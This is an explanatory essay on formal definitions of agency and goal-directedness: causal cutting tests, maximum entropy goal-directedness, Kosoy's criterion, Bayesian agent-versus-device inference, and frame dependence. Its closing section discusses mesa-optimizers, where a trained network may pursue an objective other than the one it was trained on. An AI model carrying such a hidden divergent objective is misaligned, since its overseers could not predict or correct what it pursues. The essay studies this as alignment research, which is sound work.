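| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way | The experimenter needs enough different tests |

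The proof relies on the fourth assumption alone to show that the algorithms never classify another variable as a decision. The theorem therefore assumes that only agents respond to the consequences of what they do, and shows that the procedure finds the agents in systems where this is true.

Kenton and colleagues are more concerned about the first assumption and give two examples that break it. In the first, a robot has the same utility as the person it helps, so the algorithms count the two as one agent. In the second, an agent influences its own utility only through someone else's policy. For example, a manager might pay bonuses from someone else's budget and care only about how hard the staff work. The payments affect only the staff's income, but the rule for awarding them affects how hard the staff work. The algorithms hold the staff's policy fixed while testing the manager's, so they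 don't identify the manager as an agent.

The second assumption requires the agent to always choose the best policy, which no real person does. But Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the algorithms will still find a decision, though they may find false ones too. The model must include something the agent wants or a means to it, and this must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change large enough to alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to it. For example, lowering the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.6 wouldn't make even an ideal mouse change direction, because choosing right would still succeed 55% of the time.

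### The cap, the liver and the Go player

The bottle cap fails the test in the same way as the rock. If the neck of the bottle were wider, the cap would stay the same size and the water would leak.

Under this definition, the liver doesn't optimize for money, because it would work the same way if its owner could no longer earn anything. It doesn't optimize blood sugar either, though the information-based definition allowed that it could, because it responds to changes in blood sugar but not to changes in how its own actions affect blood sugar. Suppose a drug caused the sugar that the liver releases to lower the level in the blood. The liver would respond to the fall by releasing more sugar, which would lower the level further.

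The Go player passes the test because he would play very differently if someone told him that the side with the lower score would win. The champion behind his chair doesn't change this result, since the test never involves removing the player. If he learns about the champion and wants his side to win, he may deliberately play badly so that the champion takes over, which would also be a response to the effects of his moves. Even a player who always loses to stronger opponents can pass the test, although a definition based on where the game tends to end up may not count him as an optimizer.

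The cutting test can also help determine what the player wants. Suppose he is playing for a prize. We could tell him he will get the prize whatever the result, then see whether he still changes his play when the rules for winning change. If he does, he also wants to win for its own sake, or for some other reason we left out of the model.

### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the device on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues don't consider an existing thermostat an agent because it wouldn't adapt to this change. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt and counts as an agent.

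Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, so training and policy together form an agent. In general, the policy alone isn't an agent once training stops, because it won't adapt without more training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them.

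Including the creation process also separates the cap from the rock. People who knew that the bottle had a wider neck would have made a wider cap, but nobody made or chose the rock to fit the pipe. For the liver, the process is evolution. Over many generations, natural selection would favour livers that responded correctly to the new effect of releasing sugar. If blood sugar stopped affecting survival and reproduction, selection would stop favouring livers that controlled it, so controlling blood sugar is a means to those ends. Money isn't a goal of the combined system, because livers evolved long before money existed. If we include evolution, we don't have to say that the liver is optimizing for its nearest effect.

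Everitt defends a similar view in the comments on Kenton's forum post about the paper. He says a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasts such systems with "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again, but he suspects an ant wouldn't quite qualify. He describes his thoughts on the distinction as half-developed.

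This distinction matters for Filan's question of whether a trained controller runs its own optimization. The controller and its training process can together form an agent even if the controller is a fixed list of reactions, because the training can be responsive. To answer the question, an engineer needs to know whether the controller would adapt on its own after deployment.

### Who chooses the variables?

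In the same discussion, Ryan Carey objects that the definition works only after someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. A physical system doesn't come with these labels. He doubts that there is an objective answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and concludes that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them in practice.

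Everitt agrees that the method depends on the division but points out that repetition can supply it. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between several levers, each with its own chance of a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on which lever it pulled in the first round and whether it got a reward. That reward depends on the payout mechanism, so the policy does too. If we leave the first round's lever and reward out of the graph, this chain of ordinary causes becomes a single arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. An arrow between mechanisms can therefore summarize how a system learns from experience.

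This works when a policy changes slowly compared with the events in each round. In a critique posted under *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov notes that people can change a policy after a single event, and that others who expect this take it into account. What happens within a round can then no longer be separated from what changes between rounds.

The choice of variables also affects the labels. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if it leaves out correctness. These labels all make sense, because the designer chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer in order to get correct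 readings.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency in general. They argue that an observer must first decide where the system ends, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices a *reference frame* and consider them arbitrary. The choices are probably unavoidable, but we often have good reasons to prefer one frame to another. For example, an engineer who wants to know what a program will do after training should leave the training process outside the system. Once the engineer has chosen the variables, experiments determine whether the program adapts, regardless of the engineer's preferences.

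The original abstract described an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Even then, the algorithm could require a very large number of experiments. Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But the algorithm may have to test each pair under every setting of the other variables. With 20 variables that each have two settings, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables for each pair. There may be faster methods. Everitt argues that the definition is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, even if nobody can run the experiments.

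### Gradient descent and the rolling ball

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether gradient descent counts as an agent under this definition. Flint's square-root program uses gradient descent to reduce the error (x² − 2)², and ends up at √2. If we change the error to (x² − 3)², it ends up at √3, so its final answer depends on how answers affect the error. Altair replied that calling gradient descent an agent makes sense under the definition but is far from how people normally use the word.

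The objection seems to apply to a ball in a valley too. We can treat the ball's resting place as the possible decision and its height there as the possible utility. The valley's shape is then the mechanism that determines the height of each resting place. If we reshape the valley, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. If we flatten the ground so that the resting place no longer affects the height, raising or lowering the ground doesn't change where the ball stops. The arrow from the valley's shape to the ball's behaviour therefore passes both cutting tests, and the ball counts as an agent that wants to be low.

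We can avoid this result by treating the valley's shape as an object-level variable that affects which way the ball rolls. The ball then follows a fixed rule, and no mechanism responds to another. This seems a better description of a ball, but nothing in the algorithms requires us to choose it. The theorem doesn't settle the choice either, because its fourth assumption already excludes anything that behaves like a decision without being one.

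One could instead accept that gradient descent counts as an agent. It finds different answers when answers have different effects, and training a neural network by gradient descent is part of the creation process that Kenton and colleagues call an agent. But this defence works nearly as well for the ball. If agents select actions for their effects, it seems important that some systems, unlike a ball, can represent those effects before they act.

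### How a system learns of the change

If a system doesn't act differently when the effects of its actions change, it may not be an agent, or it may just not have learned about the change. The woman with the button, for example, will keep pressing it until someone shows her convincing evidence that it destroys paintings. To apply the definition fairly, we must give the system information about the change in a form it can use, without changing its policy ourselves. If we rewire a thermostat, its new behavior doesn't show that it adapted, because we changed its policy for it.

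When a programmer edits a program, it is hard to say whether the programmer has given it information about a change or turned it into another program. Suppose a chess program contains a description of the rules and uses it to work out the consequences of its moves. If the organizers of a tournament decide that checkmate now loses, the program will keep trying to checkmate its opponent until a programmer edits that description. The first interpretation seems more natural here, because the programmer edited only a statement about the game and the program worked out its new moves. If the program instead looked up each move in a table, the programmer would have to supply the new moves.

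A related problem is that a neural network can adapt to the text or events in its *context*, the recent input it can use, even after engineers stop updating its internal numbers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a form of adaptation in language models, but doesn't report an experiment that tests it against the causal definition.

Suppose a fixed network presses one of two buttons in each of 100 rounds. Only one button gives a reward, and the network can see the results of earlier rounds. If it starts with the wrong button, it switches and then keeps pressing the rewarded one. By round 50, its choice depends on how the buttons work, so it passes if we treat its behaviour in each round as its policy. But if we define its policy as the complete rule that maps every possible history to a button, the network fails because this rule never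 changes.

The same choice arises for a person, whose brain might follow one fixed rule for learning from a lifetime of experience. If following a fixed rule disqualified a system from being an agent, humans might not be agents either. So it seems better to judge the network by its behaviour in each round. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy won't *in general* be an agent, which leaves room for this exception. A frozen network may still adapt, depending on what it can observe and how it uses its context.

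### Degrees and levels of agency

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, while Leventov thinks agency is a matter of degree. A modified thermostat supports his view. Suppose the thermostat turns on the heater for a minute, checks whether the room got warmer, and reverses its rule if the room got colder. It would then adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Those few extra lines of code would make it an agent under the definition, just as a human being is, even though it can adapt to only one kind of change.

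Miehling and colleagues turn the causal definition into a graded one, which they call *functional agency*. A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions are related to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They grade each ability separately. For example, they distinguish between systems that adapt to their context, systems that update their own parameters, and systems that reflect on how they learn. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, and humans rank highest. The requirement to represent outcomes would also exclude the ball. The grades come from descriptions of typical systems, so grading a particular system would still require a way to measure its abilities.

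Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define agency relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. A system is an agent for a given utility if its policy is a rational response in every situation. The usual standard is *best response*, choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given everything else. Any system is trivially an agent for a constant utility, because every policy is then equally good, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

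This excludes the rock but not every trivial goal. Suppose a mouse goes left on slippery ice and right on rough ice, regardless of where it ends up. Its behaviour varies, and every policy is a best response to a constant utility, so the mouse counts as a non-trivial agent for that utility. The cutting test in *Discovering Agents* is stricter. If the mouse still responds to the ice when its choice no longer affects anything, the algorithm doesn't label the choice as a decision.

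The newer work makes more progress on systems with several parts. Jørgensen and colleagues define when a simple model correctly summarizes a detailed one, including how it responds to interventions. They then prove that the actor and critic in a one-step problem can be summarized as one agent that chooses the best response for the reward, which Kenton and colleagues had proposed without proof. Another new result implies that describing a pile of rocks at a higher level can't make it an agent. If none of the parts behind a possible decision has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms, the decision can't belong to a non-trivial agent in the summary, as long as the summary preserves all the distinctions in the information available to that decision.

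Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this reduced the prediction error by 89% when the median vote decided the level of pollution, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The method may have failed in the second case because a country's choice depended on who was picked, so no stable set of national preferences could predict it.

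## Whether assuming a goal predicts behaviour better

In the simulation of voting countries, treating a country as an agent was useful only when it improved the predictions. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires to any system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls this the *intentional stance*. The alternatives are to predict behaviour from the laws of physics (the *physical stance*) or by assuming that the system works as designed (the *design stance*).

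*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples from Dennett. Newton's laws are easier to use for a falling stone than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour.

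The third example is a game-playing computer. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to the current position.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for it, but sometimes makes a mistake. Each hypothesis averages over many possible rules or goals. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

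P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. This allows 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. As an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The experimenters moved the triangle along several paths and calculated how surprising each path was under both hypotheses. The table gives the surprise in *nats*, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

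| Path | Surprise if it is a device | Surprise if it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The inefficient path also favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting to walls. The path with two destinations favours an agent only if agents can change their minds. If they can't, the path's surprise under the agent hypothesis rises to 92.1 nats, and the path favours a device instead.

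For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But guessing each of the 100 moves at random would give a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, so both hypotheses do slightly worse than guessing. The formula only compares the two hypotheses, so it can give a high probability to one that predicts poorly.

The result also depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. If the devices include every computer program, some of them plan toward goals. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of a planning program to the description, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run. Anything might then look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on complex goals. They accept that the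 final probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### How rarely a random policy does as well

*PreDCA* describes a criterion proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment. Kosoy wants an AI to find out who its user is and to help that person, so the AI needs a way to recognize agents and their goals. Her criterion applies Yudkowsky's measure to policies instead of outcomes. For a program G and a utility function U:

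g(G | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy achieves at least as much U as G's policy)

The random policy takes G's place in the world, with the same inputs and outputs. Kosoy then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The result, g − K(U), measures how much of an agent G is with respect to the goal U.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese on the left or the right in each of 20 trials and always goes to the correct side. A policy of tossing a coin each time would do as well with probability 2⁻²⁰, so g is 20 bits. If "get the cheese" takes 5 bits to describe, the mouse scores 15. The creature that twitches left or right 20 times also has a g of 20 bits for the goal of making exactly those twitches, but that goal generally takes about 20 bits to describe, so the creature scores roughly zero. *PreDCA* gives the similar example of a table that is very good at the goal of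 being exactly that table.

The penalty works only with a suitable choice of random policies. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long makes a million left-or-right choices. The goal of doing exactly what this program does takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If random policies make every choice by coin toss, this goal has a g of a million bits and a net score of about 999,000, so it would beat any ordinary goal that leaves the program even a little freedom.

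We can avoid this by choosing random programs instead of random moves, with short programs more likely. The 1,000-bit program then has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of being chosen, so its g can't be much more than 1,000 bits for any goal, and the trivial goal scores about zero. "Win the game" can still score well if it can be stated briefly and only long programs achieve it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

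Neither criterion directly measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

To calculate MEG for a given utility function, we first need to predict what an agent with that utility would do. Real agents aren't perfect, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. They then choose the policy from this set that best predicts the system's behaviour, and compare its predictions with uniform guesses:

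MEG = max over m of the average of Σ [ln m(action | observation) − ln(1/k)]

Here m ranges over the set of most random policies, k is the number of possible actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. The average is over what the system actually does.

Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it before moving. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. With a single decision like this, the most random policies have a simple form:

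m(toward the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents competence. If β is zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes more certain to approach the cheese. Suppose it actually does so 80% of the time. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's movement is then:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A uniform guess gives a log-probability of ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. If a mouse always approaches the cheese, the prediction is certain and the log-probability is zero, so the score is 0.69 nats.

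In this example, MEG equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement. The mouse goes left and right equally often, so its movement has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Once we know where the cheese is, 0.50 nats of uncertainty remain, and the difference is again 0.19 nats. The two quantities agree because the problem is symmetric.

A computer can find β by starting from any value and repeatedly adjusting it in proportion to the system's average utility minus the model's. At β = 0, the model mouse has an average utility of 0 and the real one has 0.6, so β rises until the two averages match. With many decisions in a row, the model must also account for how randomly the agent will behave later.

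MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln k over all decisions. It is zero if the system acts uniformly at random, and it reaches the maximum if the system follows the only best policy or the only worst one.
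- The score is zero if the system's actions can't affect the utility.

An older method, from research on inferring goals from behaviour, fixes β at 1 and so lacks the first property. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, it gives an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018, as though the mouse wanted the cheese more. MEG avoids the problem because doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions the same.

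The second property requires the best policy to be unique. Suppose two of three doors lead to cheese and the mouse always uses the same one of those two. The most random perfect policy uses both equally, so the score is ln ½ − ln ⅓, or 0.41 nats, compared with 1.10 if only one door led to cheese. The lower score is sensible, because a mouse choosing at random would find cheese two thirds of the time. A constant utility, for which every policy is equally good, always scores zero. MEG therefore excludes the goal that made any system an agent in the definition by Jørgensen and colleagues.

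### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate MEG for many utility functions and take the highest score. We can also choose target variables and consider every utility function that depends only on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three possibilities: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

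The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen as targets. If we allow complicated enough utility functions, any system that responds in a fixed way to each observation gets the maximum score when its own actions are the targets. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the targets. But if we leave out the variable that a system's goal concerns, we may wrongly conclude that it has no goal. They therefore treat the score as the evidence of a goal that the chosen variables provide, and a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

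They also prove that if a system's actions tell us nothing more about one set of variables, T, once we know another set, S, then:

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

An agent that plans for next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's relevant events as it does about next week. This makes the measure more practical, because we don't have to wait for the distant results.

But it doesn't solve the problem of the liver. Suppose the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through health, and better health always brings in more money. If the way the liver works is uniquely best for health, it is also uniquely best for the bank balance, and gets the maximum score for both. The theorem guarantees only that money can't score higher than health. By the same reasoning, health can't score higher than blood chemistry if the liver affects health only through the blood. So choosing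 the goal with the highest score can lead back to the liver's most immediate effects.

### A cliff in the wind

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. On 30% of moves, the wind pushes it up one extra square. The agent earns 10 points for each step in the goal square, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step anywhere else.

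The first experiment used policies that usually take the best action but sometimes act randomly. The researchers calculated MEG for the true reward, and then for the best utility function that a small neural network could find:

| Rate of random action | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
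| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As the researchers expected, more random policies generally scored lower. The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Length of the goal, in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

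MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier because more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Their explanation fits the overall trend, though the score rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that cares only about those squares. That goal is harder to achieve by chance.

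The goal that best predicts behaviour isn't necessarily the one that produced it. An agent that would accept any of four squares looks like an agent that wants only the nearest ones. We could tell them apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others.

The first row of the second table also shows a limit of the algorithm. If the neural network can represent the true reward, the best possible score is at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3. The search can get stuck, and the researchers warn that it gives only a lower bound on the best possible score.

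The scores also differ greatly between the two experiments. An optimal policy with a goal of one square scored 37.8 for the true reward, but a policy with 10% random actions scored 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG models imperfect agents as more likely to avoid mistakes that lose more reward, while the test policies were as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. Matching their low average reward requires setting the model's competence low, so it predicts their usual good moves badly. How goal-directed an error-prone system appears therefore depends on which mistakes the model assumes. Orseau and colleagues' model assumes that agents make all mistakes equally often, so it would probably describe these policies better.

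### A mouse that can only go right

MEG and mutual information come apart once the cheese is more likely to be on one side. Compare a mouse that always goes to the cheese with a clockwork mouse that always goes right. The scores, in nats, are:

| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Clockwork mouse: MEG | Clockwork mouse: mutual information | Cheese-seeking mouse: MEG | Cheese-seeking mouse: mutual information |
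|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

If the cheese is always on the right, the clockwork mouse gets the maximum MEG, because assuming that it wants the cheese predicts its movement perfectly. If someone moved the cheese, the clockwork mouse would still go right, while the other mouse would follow the cheese. The two mice have the same MEG and the same mutual information when the cheese stays on the right, so we can only tell them apart by intervening, for example by moving the cheese.

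The clockwork mouse's score also depends on counting "left" as a possible action. If the observer counts only the action the mouse can perform, k is 1 and the score is zero. Similarly, the bottle cap scores zero if sitting still is its only option, but an observer who counts "leak" as a second option can give it the full 0.69 for keeping the water in.

Orseau and colleagues' method is more cautious here. Suppose the device hypothesis allows any tendency to go right when the cheese is on the right, and a separate tendency when it is on the left. The agent hypothesis assumes a single goal, getting the cheese, and allows any rate of mistakes. If a mouse finds the cheese in 20 trials, 10 on each side, their formulas give the behaviour a probability of 1/121 under the device hypothesis and 1/21 under the agent hypothesis. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 85%. But if the cheese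 is on the right in all 20 trials, the behaviour has a probability of 1/21 under both hypotheses, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is 50%. This is a better answer than the maximum score, because "goes right" and "wants the cheese" explain the evidence equally well.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which we observe a system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different situations. The researchers suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

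If we moved the cheese permanently to the left and recalculated MEG, the clockwork mouse would again score 0.69, because always missing the cheese is the only worst policy. To distinguish the two mice, we would have to use a single β for both arrangements. If each arrangement occurred half the time, the clockwork mouse would score zero and the cheese-seeking mouse 0.69. Even then, a mouse that automatically turns toward the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. To find out whether it moves *in order to* get the cheese, we would also have to change the effects of its movements, as in the test with the icy floor, and give it time to learn.

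Despite this weakness, MacDermott and colleagues claim several advantages for MEG over the causal definition. It gives a degree instead of a yes or no, they have computed it, and it doesn't require anyone to label some variables as mechanisms, which was Carey's main complaint. They point out that their first mouse example has the same causal structure as the one in *Discovering Agents*, yet the older algorithm finds an agent only when someone supplies the labels. However, calculating MEG requires trying out other policies in the system's environment, so past records aren't enough, and it may take too much computation in complex environments.

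### Observers who have the source code

Filan objected to definitions based on prediction because someone with a program's source code can compute what it will do without assuming a goal. The objection works against Orseau and colleagues' method if we want an answer that doesn't depend on the observer. For someone who knows the code of a deterministic program, the device hypothesis predicts every action with certainty. The agent hypothesis can't do better, so the probability that the program is an agent can't exceed one half.

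Kosoy's score compares a system with random policies, and MEG compares it with random guesses, so neither changes when an observer reads the system's code. A perfect cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 even if the observer has a complete wiring diagram of its brain.

This answers Filan's objection, but the measures no longer capture quite what Dennett meant. He was interested in whether assuming a goal predicts behaviour better than other methods do, and MEG only measures whether it predicts better than guessing. The clockwork mouse scores so high because MEG doesn't compare "wants the cheese" with "goes right". Adding simple mechanical rules to the comparison would help, but someone would have to decide which rules are simple enough to include.

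### Agents that are wrong and agents that fail

Both measures have a problem with the woman who presses a button because she thinks it creates paintings, when it destroys them. Suppose this woman, Alice, presses the button on all 20 occasions when she could. A policy that tosses a coin each time has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of destroying as many paintings, so under Kosoy's criterion the goal of destroying paintings gets a g of 20 bits. The goal of creating them gets zero, because every other policy leaves at least as many paintings.

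The same problem arises with the Go player who has a champion, Shin, behind his chair. If most random policies play so badly that Shin takes over, they win about 99% of games, compared with the player's own 70%. Nearly every random policy then does better than he does, so g is close to zero for winning and large for losing.

The commenter who invented Alice in a comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* thinks such mistaken agents are the only problem with Kosoy's approach. They otherwise endorse what they call "goal relativism", the view that we can see any behaviour as optimizing for something and use simplicity to choose among the goals.

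One remedy is to ascribe beliefs as well as goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses the idea of an *as-if agent*, a system whose effects on its environment are roughly rational decisions under some theory of rationality. In the paper's simplified theory, an agent acts as if to maximize the probability of a goal event, given its beliefs. We could then say that Alice wants to create paintings and believes that the button creates them.

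But her presses fit equally well with her wanting to destroy paintings and believing that the button does so, so we can't choose between the two descriptions by counting presses. The evidence people gave her supports the first description, in which she is mistaken about the button. We could confirm it by convincing her of the truth and seeing whether she stops. That would test counterfactual responsiveness, so in this case we need the causal approach to learn which goal to use in our predictions.

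Another problem with MEG is that it doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. Alice gets the maximum score both for creating paintings and for destroying them, and a mouse that always runs away from the cheese likewise scores 0.69 for getting it. MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and consistently terrible performance is unlikely to be accidental. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to policies that do worse than a random one.

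The reply is reasonable for a mouse that dislikes cheese, which the negative version would correctly describe as avoiding cheese. But the negative version would also describe a hungry mouse that way if its faulty nose always sent it in the wrong direction. If a Go player faces an opponent nobody could beat, every policy has the same chance of winning, so he scores zero for winning no matter how hard he tries. MEG measures how a system's behaviour relates to an outcome, which is a poor guide to the system's aims when the system is badly mistaken or has no chance of succeeding.

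### Frames and mechanisms

Each of these methods requires the observer to choose something: a list of possible devices, a distribution of random policies, or a set of actions and targets. Abel and colleagues argue that every account of agency needs such choices, which they call a reference frame, and give examples of how much can depend on them.

One choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or the surroundings. For a learning program, we could count the whole neural network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that this choice can change important quantities, such as which policy is optimal.

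Another is what counts as the source of an action. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it. They argue that even this distinction depends on the choice of causal variables, as the labels in *Discovering Agents* did.

The observer must also decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.

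Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to future work. Their examples of empty goals suggest that some choices of frame are better than others. Assuming that the broken thermostat has a goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees predicts nothing beyond what the description "always sets 20 degrees" already predicts. They also suggest that Dennett's standard could become a rule for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain.

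Filan, by contrast, considers agency a mechanical fact about how a system works. He regards gradient ascent as an optimization algorithm because he can see that each step slightly improves its objective, and he wants a definition that uses such internal details. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A car's velocity depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose the road as the frame, the velocity is a fact about the car. Similarly, once an engineer has decided which program to examine and which outcomes matter, whether the program compares those outcomes before acting may be a fact about the program.

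The main disagreement is about whether behaviour is enough to establish agency. In principle, someone could copy every move that a Go program would make into an enormous table and play from the table instead. The table and the program would have the same MEG, and Orseau and colleagues' method would assign them the same probability of being an agent, because both measures depend only on what a system does. Kosoy's g could differ between them, because in her full theory it also depends on a program's source code and the computations it runs. If agency depends on mechanism, the program may be an optimizer without the table being one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that understanding a system's internal algorithm could reveal which variables its goals involve, and could give an answer that holds up better in new situations. In 2024 they thought the methods for doing this were too immature and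 behavioural measures were more practical for the time being.

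## Finding optimization in trained neural networks

Tests of behaviour can't distinguish a Go program from a table of its moves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

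In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, one program lists "left" and "right", calculates that they succeed 30% and 70% of the time, and picks the option with the higher number. Another program contains only the rule "go right". Both go right, but only the first is an optimizer. The bottle cap isn't one either, because the search that produced it took place in its designer's head. Nor are most plants, which on this account follow rules that evolution selected. Flint's square-root program is an optimizer because it tries one estimate after another and contains a formula for the error.

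Training a neural network is also a search through possible settings of the network's internal numbers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces runs a search of its own, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective can differ from the base optimizer's objective, a worry Filan also had about his controller. Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The network might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door and some red objects that weren't doors.

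The definition is the kind Filan asked for, because it depends on the algorithm and not on the results. But a trained network is a long list of numbers, none of them labeled as the objective. It is also unclear what counts as a search. Many networks compute a score for each possible output and return the highest-scoring one. Read literally, the definition could cover an image classifier that chooses its label this way, though Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers don't in general optimize. We could exclude them by requiring the network to score each option by predicting its consequences.

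### Goals without search

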